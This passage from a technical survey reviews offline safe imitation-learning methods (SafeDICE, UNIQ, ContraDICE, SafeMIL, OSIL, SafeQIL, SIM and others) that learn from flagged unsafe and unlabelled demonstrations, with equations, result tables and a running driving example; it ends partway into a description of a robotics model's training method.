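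$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}\big[e^{A(s,a)-1}\big], \qquad A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s),$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state and $s'$ is the state after the step. The number $\nu(s)$ works like an estimate of how well things can go from that state, and $A$ plays the same role as in MisoDICE, although the reward now comes from flagged demonstrations. The objective is convex in $\nu$, which means that it has no false minima, although this doesn't extend to the parameters of the neural network that represents $\nu$.

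The solution gives each unlabelled step a weight $w = e^{A-1}$, which is never negative, and the policy learns by behaviour cloning with these weights. On a simulated walking robot, performance got worse when Jang and colleagues removed either the flagged labels or the constraint that the distribution be attainable.

### How much safer SafeDICE's policies were

The main experiments covered five simulated tasks. Three came from the Real-World RL suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot walk, and making a four-legged robot walk. The other two came from Safety Gym, where a small robot drives to goals or presses buttons and incurs a cost for entering hazard zones or touching obstacles. For each task, Jang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy that accounted for the cost and one that did not, then recorded both. The unlabelled set held 5,000 trajectories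 for the cart task and 2,000 for each of the others.

| Task | Flagged trajectories | Cost of safe demonstrations | Cost, plain cloning | Cost, SafeDICE | Runs over the limit, cloning | Runs over the limit, SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 72 | 184 | 155 | 48% | 34% |
| Walker | 10 | 56 | 152 | 69 | 22% | 0% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 97 | 178 | 148 | 38% | 24% |
| Goal | 50 | 14 | 51 | 39 | 38% | 21% |
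| Button | 50 | 12 | 98 | 71 | 49% | 30% |

SafeDICE had a lower average cost than every other imitation method in the comparison. These included DWBC, which weights each step by a classifier's output, and a method that learns a reward by assuming that every unlabelled trajectory is better than every flagged one. SafeDICE's return was within about two points of plain cloning's (on a scale where 100 is roughly the demonstrators' level) except on Button, where SafeDICE scored 71 and plain cloning scored 89. The safe demonstrations for Button had a much lower return than the flagged ones, so a good imitation of them should also have a lower return.

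However, SafeDICE's cost came close to the safe demonstrators' only on Walker, where it was still slightly higher. Its cost was nearly three times theirs on Goal and nearly six times theirs on Button. On Cartpole, the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 404, compared with 393 for plain cloning. Jang and colleagues attribute this to some starting positions of the cart that make violations unavoidable. That can't be the whole explanation, because COptiDICE, an offline reinforcement learning method that receives the true reward and cost of every step, averaged 184 on the same measure.

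On Walker, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew when the flagged set was cut from 50 trajectories to 5. SafeDICE also stayed ahead at every tested ratio of unsafe to safe trajectories, from 4:1 to 1:4.

### What the subtraction leaves in

SafeDICE can remove only the kinds of bad behaviour that the flagged set contains. Suppose 70% of the unlabelled journeys are careful, 15% involve tailgating and 15% involve running red lights, and the company has flagged only tailgaters. Removing the tailgating raises the share of red-light running from 15% to about 18%. Even if red-light runners make up a tenth of the flagged set, tailgating still determines $\alpha$, and red-light running is still 16% of what remains.

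Seo and colleagues report a similar problem on a larger set of tasks. SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks because the flagged set did not adequately cover the unsafe behaviour. FISOR, which receives the true rewards and costs, met the limit on 34 of 38, but its return was notably lower. Jang and colleagues had a better result on a small grid, where SafeDICE avoided both kinds of bad route. The flagged and unlabelled sets contained these routes in different proportions, and by the arithmetic above, such success should depend on how much the proportions differ.

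Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) make a broader objection in *UNIQ*. They argue that SafeDICE imitates whatever remains of the unlabelled data after subtraction, and that this remainder may not be worth imitating if the data are poor. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* repeats this criticism and adds that SafeDICE cannot use expert demonstrations when the company has some.

The objection is correct when the unlabelled data contain several kinds of bad behaviour. In the UNIQ experiments, though, the unlabelled data came from one safe policy and one unsafe policy, so an accurate subtraction would have left mostly safe behaviour. SafeDICE still did badly there when safe trajectories were scarce. One likely reason is that the formula divides by $1-\alpha$, which magnifies every estimation error. The errors double if half the data are unsafe, and grow 17-fold if 16 of every 17 trajectories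 are unsafe. The proven limit doesn't account for this because it assumes exact distributions.

### UNIQ: a distance that stays finite

UNIQ maximises a different distance from the flagged data. It learns a reward that is low for flagged steps and high elsewhere, along with a policy that maximises it. A penalty on large rewards keeps the distance finite. For example, if the penalty for each state-action pair is half the square of its reward, the best reward is $d_\pi - d_N$. The distance is then half the sum of the squared differences between $d_\pi$ and $d_N$, so it never exceeds 1.

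Instead of learning the reward directly, UNIQ trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total reward from taking action $a$ and acting well afterwards. The value of a state is $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the reward implied by these estimates is $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r_Q] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] + \psi(r_Q).$$

The terms lower the reward on flagged steps, raise the value of the starting states, and penalise large rewards. Hoang and colleagues call this cooperative learning because the reward and the policy both change to lower the same objective, whereas in GAIL one lowers it and the other raises it. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) uses the same idea. However, UNIQ's objective is not convex in $Q$, so unlike SafeDICE's, it may have local minima that are not global.

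UNIQ also has a different target from SafeDICE. With the squared distance and the three pairs above, the safe distribution is 0.38 away from the flagged one, while a policy that always keeps a long gap is 0.67 away, so maximizing the distance favors the long-gap policy. UNIQ's reward for varied actions partly offsets this, but its objective doesn't tie the policy to how safe drivers behave.

The flagged set is usually too small to estimate the first term of the objective well. UNIQ therefore computes that term from the unlabelled steps, weighting each one by $d_N/d_U$, which it gets from classifiers. In the example, the weight is 3.2 for tailgating and 0.22 for keeping a long gap. Hoang and colleagues say this weighting makes the result independent of the quality of the unlabelled data.

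That claim can hold for the values if the ratios are exact, but it probably doesn't hold for the finished policy. Choosing actions directly from $Q$ was unstable in the paper's tests, so UNIQ's last stage clones the unlabelled steps with weights $e^{Q-V}$. If unsafe actions are 16 times as common as safe ones in the recordings, the safe actions' weights must be more than 16 times as large for the policy to favour them.

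### UNIQ's costs and returns

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on four Safety Gym tasks, using two robots (Point, and the harder-to-control Car) and the same Goal and Button tasks. Each unlabelled set contained 1,600 trajectories from the unsafe policy and 1,600, 400 or 100 from the safe one, so the safe share was 50%, 20% or 6%. The table gives average costs, with a policy trained only on safe demonstrations for comparison:

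| Task | Limit | Safe data only | SafeDICE, 50% safe | SafeDICE, 20% | SafeDICE, 6% | UNIQ, 50% safe | UNIQ, 20% | UNIQ, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 25 | 26.0 | 36.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 40.6 |
| Car-Goal | 25 | 23.6 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 15.4 | 31.0 | 53.1 |
| Point-Button | 25 | 29.1 | 66.5 | 114.6 | 128.6 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 55.5 |
| Car-Button | 50 | 56.7 | 116.2 | 198.1 | 232.5 | 35.9 | 65.8 | 144.0 |

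UNIQ had the lowest average cost in all twelve settings, compared with SafeDICE, plain cloning, DWBC, a preference-based method and IQ-Learn, the imitation method from which UNIQ takes its $Q$-based approach. But UNIQ stayed within the limit in only five settings. These were all four with 50% safe data, one with 20% and none with 6%, so the quality of the unlabelled data clearly mattered. SafeDICE never met the limit, and with 6% safe data its costs were about the same as plain cloning's.

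A low average cost can also hide very unsafe runs. In the five settings where UNIQ met the limit on average, the worst tenth of its runs averaged about 2.5 to 4 times the limit.

UNIQ's caution reduced its returns. With 50% safe data, it had a lower cost than the policy trained only on safe demonstrations on every task, but also a lower return. On Point-Button, its return was 8.8, compared with 16.4 for the policy trained on safe data and 23.0 for SafeDICE. This fits UNIQ's objective, which rewards differing from the flagged demonstrations instead of resembling the safe ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that avoiding the unsafe actions left no high-return options on the Button tasks. Users who need higher returns might prefer a method that is only as cautious as the safe demonstrations.

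The number of flagged trajectories that UNIQ needs depends on how visible the unsafe behaviour is. In two tasks where a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot had to stay under a speed limit, one flagged trajectory was enough. On the cheetah task, UNIQ had a cost of 0 and a return of 2,755, while SafeDICE had a cost of 576 and a return of 2,910. The unsafe cheetah had an average cost of 627 and the safe one 14, so a single flagged trajectory probably contained hundreds of examples of speeding. On the Safety Gym Goal tasks, costs tended to keep falling as the flagged set grew from 25 trajectories to 500.

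Hoang and colleagues also tested UNIQ on the Safety Gym data that Jang and colleagues had used. UNIQ reached a lower cost than SafeDICE there too, so its advantage doesn't come only from a favourable choice of data. In another test, Hoang and colleagues tried learning from the flagged demonstrations alone, either with UNIQ's objective or by simply making the flagged actions less probable. Both versions gave inconsistent results, which showed that the flagged demonstrations were not enough without recordings of other behaviour.

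### ContraDICE: expert and flagged data together

Hoang and colleagues designed ContraDICE, the method in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, for a learner that has a few expert demonstrations as well as flagged and unlabelled ones. It minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_B),$$

where $d_G$ is the distribution of the good demonstrations and $d_B$ that of the bad ones. Here $\alpha$ is a setting that the engineer chooses, not the unknown mixing ratio of SafeDICE.

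Subtracting one convex function from another usually gives something that is hard to minimise, but here both divergences contain the same curved part, $\sum d_\pi \log d_\pi$. Collecting terms gives

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d_\pi \log d_\pi + \sum_{s,a} d_\pi\,\big(\alpha \log d_B - \log d_G\big).$$

The second sum is linear in $d_\pi$, so the objective is convex whenever $\alpha \le 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ the curved part disappears, and above 1 it becomes concave, which pushes the solution towards extremes. Hoang and colleagues note that convexity need not hold for other measures of divergence. *DualCOIL* has the same objective and convexity result.

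Convexity does not remove the infinities. If the experts take a step that no flagged demonstration contains, $d_B$ is zero there, and the second divergence is infinite for any policy that takes that step. In practice, the method estimates the distributions with classifiers, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the estimated values are finite but can be extreme.

The setting $\alpha$ also changes the target. If every distribution were attainable, the best one would be proportional to $(d_G/d_B^{\,\alpha})^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. With the safe drivers from the three-pair example as the experts, $\alpha = 0$ reproduces their distribution, with long gaps 60% of the time and medium gaps 39%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 changes these shares to 83% and 17%, and $\alpha = 0.9$ puts more than 99.99% on long gaps. Medium gaps are acceptable, but a strong avoidance term almost entirely removes them because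 flagged drivers keep them more often than long gaps.

### Extracting ContraDICE's policy

To learn offline, ContraDICE rewrites its objective in terms of $d_U$, which here covers the good and unlabelled data together:

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_U) - \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Psi], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d_G}{d_U} - \alpha\log\frac{d_B}{d_U}.$$

The policy should stay near the recorded data while favoring steps with a high $\Psi$, which are typical of the good demonstrations but not the bad ones. One classifier estimates each ratio. The method then learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that also takes later steps into account.

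The exact objective for $Q$ contains an exponential that can make training unstable, so Hoang and colleagues replace the exponential with a linear lower bound. The new objective is convex in $Q$, but it equals the original only when the reward implied by $Q$ is zero everywhere. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee a low value of the original, so the evidence for this change is mainly experimental. When they kept the exponential and clipped its input instead, performance dropped, and on some tasks the policy failed to learn.

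The policy is trained by cloning the good and unlabelled steps with weights $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. The more usual weight is $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. Since $V$ is the same for every action in a state, both lead to the same ideal policy, but leaving $V$ out avoids errors in estimating it. The simpler weights gave better and steadier results.

### What flagged data added

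Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated environments, covering four walking or running robots, four tasks for a robot hand and one kitchen task. Each learner had a single expert trajectory and 10 or 25 flagged ones. The unlabelled data combined a large set of poorer recordings with 30 expert trajectories for the walking robots, 100 for the hand and one for the kitchen. On a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is a reference expert, the average scores were:

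| Method | Labelled data used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Flagged | 19.5 |
| ReCOIL | Expert | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without flagged data | Expert | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Expert and flagged | 94.1 |

SafeDICE did not receive the expert trajectory, so its low score is not a fair measure of how well it uses flagged data. The last two rows are a better test because they differ only in whether the method used flagged demonstrations, which added 15 points. The gain varied a lot. On one version of a task in which the hand moves an object, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while on one version of a door-opening task it was already at the expert's level without flagged demonstrations. A cruder way of using all three kinds of data, adapted from DWBC, averaged only 9.2.

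ContraDICE reached its best scores with one expert trajectory and ten flagged ones, and it still did well with a single flagged trajectory. Without flagged data, it needed three to five expert trajectories. Hoang and colleagues estimate from this that two to five flagged trajectories are about as useful as one expert trajectory. When they reduced the number of expert trajectories hidden in the unlabelled data, ContraDICE still came close to the expert on seven of eight tasks. But with plenty of labelled expert data, ILID, a method that discards steps unconnected to good behaviour, could do better on the walking robots than the version of ContraDICE without flagged data.

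Hoang and colleagues' method needs more careful tuning than SafeDICE. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each dataset, from 0.2 to 0.8, and $\beta$ from 3 to 30. Some of their scores drop steeply as $\beta$ changes, although they describe performance as consistent over a wide range. With random data for the cheetah, the score was 2 at $\beta = 10$ and 83 at $\beta = 15$. With random data for a hopping robot, it was 20 at $\beta = 15$ and 94 at $\beta = 30$. A car company could find the right value only by testing policies in a simulator or on a road, a search that Jang and colleagues designed SafeDICE to avoid.

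The scores also don't measure safety, and nobody counted violations. The flagged trajectories came from random, half-trained or otherwise less skilled behaviour, and for some of the hand tasks they were human demonstrations. ContraDICE learned to avoid clumsy behaviour. The difference between careful and reckless driving could be harder to learn than the difference between an expert and a beginner.

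### Flagged data that the experimenters made

In the safety experiments with SafeDICE and UNIQ, the researchers trained a policy to ignore costs and drew both the flagged set and the unsafe part of the unlabelled set from it. The flagged examples were therefore representative of the behaviour the learner had to remove. In the ContraDICE experiments, the flagged trajectories were even part of the unlabelled data.

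Real crash recordings would be less representative because they include the last seconds before each impact, which have few counterparts in ordinary reckless driving. Suppose that braking hard just behind a lorry makes up 1% of the steps in the flagged journeys but only 0.01% of those in the unlabelled ones. The ratio of unlabelled to flagged frequency for that step is 0.01, so SafeDICE would set $\alpha$ no higher than 0.01 and remove almost none of the tailgating. The company could cut each recording some time before the crash, but it would have to decide where the ordinary driving ended. UNIQ has a related problem because a flagged trajectory may also contain good steps, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. SafeMIL and OSIL, both by Burnwal and colleagues, try to infer which steps were unsafe.

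The researchers also tested every policy in the environment that had produced its demonstrations. Safety Gym varies the surroundings between episodes, but in the same way in training and testing. Few safety violations in these tests therefore don't show that a policy would avoid the same hazards under new conditions. All three methods finish with weighted cloning, which gives a policy no guidance in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

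## Simulation experiments: turning labels on whole trajectories into step-by-step costs

A recording of a crash may last half an hour when the driving that caused it took only ten seconds. The label covers the whole recording, so it doesn't show which ten seconds mattered. SafeMIL and OSIL address this by learning a cost for each state-action pair.

### One label for a bag of items

Multiple-instance learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such labels. The learner receives bags of items, with one label for each bag. In the standard version, a bag is bad if at least one item in it is bad, and good only if every item is good. Suppose a rater labels three journeys:

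| Journey | Manoeuvres | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtaking, reversing, tailgating | Bad |
| 2 | Overtaking, merging | Good |
| 3 | Reversing, merging | Good |

The good labels on journeys 2 and 3 rule out overtaking, reversing and merging, so tailgating must have made journey 1 bad. Journey 1 alone would leave three possible causes. In the setting of SafeMIL and OSIL, however, the company has only flagged and unlabelled journeys, and an unlabelled journey can't be used to rule out any behaviour.

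### SafeMIL: comparing bags of trajectories

SafeMIL therefore fills its bags with trajectories instead of steps. One bag holds $K$ flagged trajectories and the other holds $K$ unlabelled ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the second bag contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this probability is 5% for $K = 1$ and 99.9% for $K = 128$.

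Burnwal and colleagues assume that all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost, so a bag containing a safe trajectory has a lower average cost than a flagged bag. The comparison depends heavily on this assumption, because one safe trajectory among 128 lowers the average by less than 1%, and ordinary variation among the unsafe ones could easily hide that difference. The comparison is more reliable when the unlabelled data contain many safe trajectories.

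A network gives each step a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag $B$ is its average total cost:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training uses the same loss that Brown and colleagues used to learn rewards from rankings, with the flagged bag as the one that should score higher. The bags hold short segments of five or ten steps to save computation. Some segments of a flagged journey show good driving, but the flagged average should still be higher over a large bag.

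SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled trajectories, giving each one the weight

$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

with $\beta = 0.5$ in the experiments. A trajectory with a total cost of 1 gets 55 times the weight of one with a total of 3. So the method learns a cost for each step and then adds the costs up again into one weight for the whole journey. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by $1-\hat c(s,a)$. On the two tasks where they compared the schemes, safety and return were about the same.

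### How safe SafeMIL's policies were

The experiments used six simulated tasks from a public collection of recordings. In three, a walking, swimming or four-legged robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The other three are the Goal and Button tasks from Safety Gym, and a task in which the same small robot circles close to a boundary. Each learner received 50 flagged and 200 unlabelled trajectories. All had high returns, but the unsafe ones came from the top quarter by cost and the safe ones from the bottom quarter, so the data contained no borderline cases. On the walking task, the average cost was 325 for unsafe trajectories and 12 for safe ones.

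The table shows average costs relative to COptiDICE, which learned from the true reward and cost of every step. A cost of 0 matches COptiDICE's cost, and a return of 1 matches its return. The ranking method assumes every unlabelled trajectory is better than every flagged one.

| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | Ranking method | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst fifth of runs | SafeMIL, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
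| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| Point-Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 | 0.94 |
| Point-Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 1.46 |
| Point-Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest imitation method on the three speed-limit tasks. On the navigation tasks, it was the safest only on Point-Goal, and it did no better than plain cloning on Point-Button. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best competitor, but such ratios mean little because the scale sets COptiDICE's cost to zero. If COptiDICE's actual cost on Ant were 20, for example, SafeMIL's apparent thirtyfold advantage over the ranking method would be about twofold. A score of zero isn't a safety standard either, since plain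 cloning had a lower cost than COptiDICE on Point-Button.

It is also uncertain whether large bags help. With bags of one, SafeMIL makes the same comparison as the ranking method, which was much safer on Point-Circle. On Swimmer, SafeMIL's cost fell as the bags grew and then levelled off. On Point-Goal, bags of one or eight were slightly safer than larger ones. Burnwal and colleagues did not vary the number of flagged trajectories for SafeMIL.

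### How a harmless step gets a high cost

A short calculation shows which steps SafeMIL's loss singles out. Let $n_x$ be the share of flagged steps that are of type $x$, and $u_x$ the share of unlabelled steps. With very large bags of segments $H$ steps long, and ignoring the discount, the flagged bag's score exceeds the other's by

$$H\sum_x \hat c(x)\,(n_x-u_x).$$

Training makes this difference as large as possible. It therefore pushes the cost towards 1 for every step that is more common in the flagged data and towards 0 for every step that is less common. Suppose the company's tailgaters do much of their driving on motorways:

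| Step | Share of flagged steps | Share of unlabelled steps | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway, safe gap | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Tailgating | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropping back from a lorry | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The learned cost correctly penalises tailgating, but it also penalises careful motorway driving, because such driving is typical of the flagged drivers. A careful journey entirely on motorways would get a higher total cost than a journey half in the city and half spent tailgating. The learned cost also penalises dropping back from a lorry.

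Journeys certified as good would fix the first mistake but not the second. A single careful motorway journey is enough to show that keeping a safe gap doesn't make a journey bad. But every journey in which a driver drops back from a lorry also contains tailgating, so no good journey can show the same for dropping back.

### OSIL: cloning with a cost penalty

OSIL starts from the constrained decision problem, with a limit $b$ on total cost, but is given neither the reward nor the cost. To replace the reward, Burnwal and colleagues assume that the unlabelled trajectories all have a high return, though their costs may vary. This is more realistic than SafeDICE's division into safe and flagged behaviour, which doesn't allow for trajectories of intermediate risk.

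If $\pi_U$ is the policy that produced the recordings and $J_r$ is the total reward, then

$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D^{\max}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can change the expected return, and $D^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The learner can't change $J_r(\pi_U)$, so it raises the guaranteed minimum by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Behaviour cloning does this approximately, and it needs no rewards.

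The guarantee is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, a divergence of only 0.01 allows a loss of 20 out of a possible 100. Cloning also minimises the average divergence over recorded states instead of the maximum. Burnwal and colleagues reply that large divergences should occur only in states that $\pi_U$ rarely visits. But the cost penalty is meant to move the new policy away from $\pi_U$, so the new policy may visit those states more often.

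OSIL's cost model uses an encoder to turn each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and a linear layer to turn that list into a cost between 0 and 1. One training loss pushes the total cost of flagged segments above that of unlabelled ones. The other, a contrastive loss, makes the encodings of steps similar within a five-step segment and different across segments. Neighbouring steps therefore tend to get similar costs.

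This suits dangers that build up over several moments. It suits recoveries less well, because a driver drops back from a lorry immediately after tailgating it, so the two actions will tend to get similar costs. In the experiments, the contrastive loss lowered the policies' costs on every task except Swimmer.

A second network, $Q_c(s,a)$, estimates the total future cost of taking an action and then following the policy. The policy minimises

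$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term is for cloning, and the second penalizes expected cost. The penalty can discourage an action that is harmless in itself but leads to trouble, such as changing lanes into a small gap. The factor $\alpha$ changes during training. It rises to 2.7 times its base value if the estimated cost of the policy's actions is 1 higher than that of the recorded actions, and falls to 0.37 times the base value if it is 1 lower.

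The limit $b$ does not appear in this formula, so OSIL makes driving safer without targeting a particular violation rate. Unlike weighted cloning, it evaluates actions that are not in the recorded data. This could help it find safer actions, but $Q_c$ may be very inaccurate for actions outside the data.

### Results for OSIL, and how much flagged data it needs

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six tasks, with 50 flagged trajectories from the top 30% by cost. The unlabelled set now contained every high-return trajectory, whatever its cost. Relative to a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs, OSIL's average cost across the tasks was nearly 2.8 times lower than the best competitor's, and its return remained competitive. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to the trajectories of intermediate cost.

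On Point-Circle, results gradually got worse as the flagged set shrank from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5, and as the unlabelled set shrank from 673 to 100, but OSIL outperformed the other methods at every size. It also outperformed them when a fifth of the flagged trajectories were actually drawn at random from the unlabelled set, though more mislabelling made it perform worse.

In one test, Burnwal and colleagues filled the flagged set with trajectories that had both a high cost and a low return, and added low-return trajectories to the unlabelled data. No method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks they tried. They explain that a robot can fail at its task in many ways, so a small flagged set gives poor coverage of each kind of failure and even poorer coverage of unsafe behaviour. A journey that ends in a crash doesn't reach its destination, so crash recordings, the company's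 most obvious flagged data, would have the same problem.

### Checking whether the right step gets the cost

A simulator records the true cost of every step, so researchers can check a learned cost against it. Burnwal and colleagues did not do this for SafeMIL. For OSIL, they compared predicted and true totals for whole trajectories, which matched well on Walker, Ant and Point-Circle, and partly on the other three tasks. But a cost model can predict every total correctly and still assign the cost to the wrong steps, for instance by spreading it evenly over the trajectory.

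They also trained OSIL with the true costs. On the speed-limit tasks, where the cost depends simply on speed, the resulting policies were nearly identical to those trained with learned costs. On Point-Circle, the true costs gave a better policy. On Point-Goal and Point-Button, the policies trained with learned costs had low costs but lower returns than those trained with true costs. This is consistent with the model penalising some harmless steps, although the test can't show which ones.

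*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) examined which steps the costs are assigned to. The method learns from trajectories that a rater has accepted or rejected, so it has the labels for good trajectories that SafeMIL and OSIL lack. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to get the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98, the probability is about 0.49, and the second step accounts for nearly all of the drop. A step that is common in accepted trajectories gets a factor near 1 even when it occurs in a rejected one. In tests on simulated robots, the low factors coincided with the violations.

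The method assumes that a violation can't be undone, so raters can narrow down when it happened. If a trajectory was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. Such checkpoints could also show that a recovery wasn't the violation. If the rater rejects the part of the journey before the driver drops back from the lorry, dropping back can't be the reason.

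Low and colleagues caution that their factors are useful training signals, not the true costs. To see one reason, suppose a rater rejects any journey with more than 25 seconds of tailgating. A model that predicted the verdict perfectly at every moment would assign the whole drop to the 26th second and none to the first 25.

### SafeQIL: safe demonstrations and visible rewards

A company with no flagged journeys might still have some journeys that are certainly safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) starts from 40 human demonstrations per task, all free of violations. The agent also receives the task reward and trains in a simulator, but it never receives the cost.

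Their method, SafeQIL, treats unfamiliar states as suspect. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The reward for a step is then

$$R = \phi(s)\,r(s,a) + (1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

The agent earns the task reward $r$ in familiar states and mostly gets a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Before weighting, the penalty is about −0.7 when $\phi$ is 0.5 and −4.6 when $\phi$ is 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated one. Together, these give the agent a reason to return to familiar states after a mistake, which weighted cloning does not.

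The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on all four test tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with their rewards and with reinforcement learning that ignored safety:

| Task | Human reward | Reward, no safety | Cost, no safety | Reward, SafeQIL | Cost, SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 11.4 | 27.5 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Point-Circle | 24.3 | 58.8 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Car-Button | 14.1 | 19.5 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 70.1 |
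| Car-Push | 7.5 | 1.5 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 57.2 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 93% but never came close to the humans' record, and its reward was negative on two tasks. VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint from the demonstrations, had a lower cost than SafeQIL on Point-Circle (5.5) with about the same reward. It also had lower costs on the two car tasks, but much worse rewards.

Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost on Point-Goal from 34 to 45, close to that of the agent that ignored safety. But the penalty applies whether a state is dangerous or the demonstrators merely had no reason to visit it. For example, a policy would be penalised for driving down an empty side street that no careful driver used, just as it would for driving on the pavement.

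More demonstrations often worsened the results. When SafeQIL had eight times as many demonstrations, its cost rose to 43.9 on Point-Goal and 77.3 on Car-Push. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted between recording sessions, so that the data contained conflicting actions for similar states.

### Sorting trajectories by known cost and reward

In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) consider a learner that knows both the reward and the cost, but their method, SIM, uses only the totals for each trajectory. They argue that estimates of future cost at each state, like OSIL's $Q_c$, are often wrong and make policies too cautious or too reckless.

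SIM's agent practises in a simulator and collects sets of good and bad trajectories from its own attempts. A trajectory is good if its reward reaches a threshold and its cost is within the limit, and bad if its reward falls below a second threshold or its cost exceeds the limit. A classifier learns to distinguish steps in bad trajectories from steps in good trajectories and the agent's current steps. The agent learns to avoid steps that the classifier labels as bad, and adds new trajectories to both sets as it improves.

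In a small example by Hoang and colleagues, a policy chooses among four routes. One route has a below-average reward and a cost of 4, which is over the limit. Removing it and scaling up the probabilities of the others raises the average reward from 3.5 to 3.6 and lowers the average cost from 1.83 to 1.4. (The paper gives average costs of 2 and 1.6, which do not match its table of costs.) Hoang and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement holds generally, provided some policy can produce the remaining trajectories in the right proportions. Learning only from bad trajectories does not guarantee that the reward will improve.

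On six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 18, SIM had the highest reward of the methods that stayed safe, ahead of four established algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. Hoang and colleagues also tested versions that used only the good or only the bad trajectories on two tasks, and both did worse than SIM. Cloning did worse on two other tasks, where copying good trajectories gave high rewards but exceeded the cost limit, and adding an avoidance term led to either low rewards or unsafe policies.

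SIM's classifier can also misjudge which steps are dangerous, and Hoang and colleagues did not check for this. But unlike SafeMIL and OSIL, SIM can correct such errors through practice. If the agent wrongly treats a dangerous step as harmless, it will take that step, exceed the limit and get new bad trajectories to learn from. This requires an agent that produces both good and bad trajectories, so SIM can't start if the limit is so strict that the agent never produces a good one. Hoang and colleagues trained the starting policy with a looser limit of 28, partly so that it would produce more unsafe trajectories.

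## Tests on robots and in changed surroundings

Nearly all the experiments on avoiding flagged behaviour used the same simulator to produce the demonstrations and to run the tests. A simulator may leave out problems that real robots face, such as slipping cloth, camera delays and worn parts. But most tests on real robots count completed tasks instead of safety violations, and many take place in familiar surroundings.

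### How π∗0.6 labels its actions

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced π∗0.6, a model that controls two robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. The announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), says it is easy to get a robot trained by imitation to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time, and attributes this to compounding error. The company's remedy is Recap, a training method that conditions the policy on a label for each action.

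Recap first trains a value model, a network that estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. People mark each recorded run as a success or a failure. The model learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left at each moment of a successful run, and a large negative number for failed runs.

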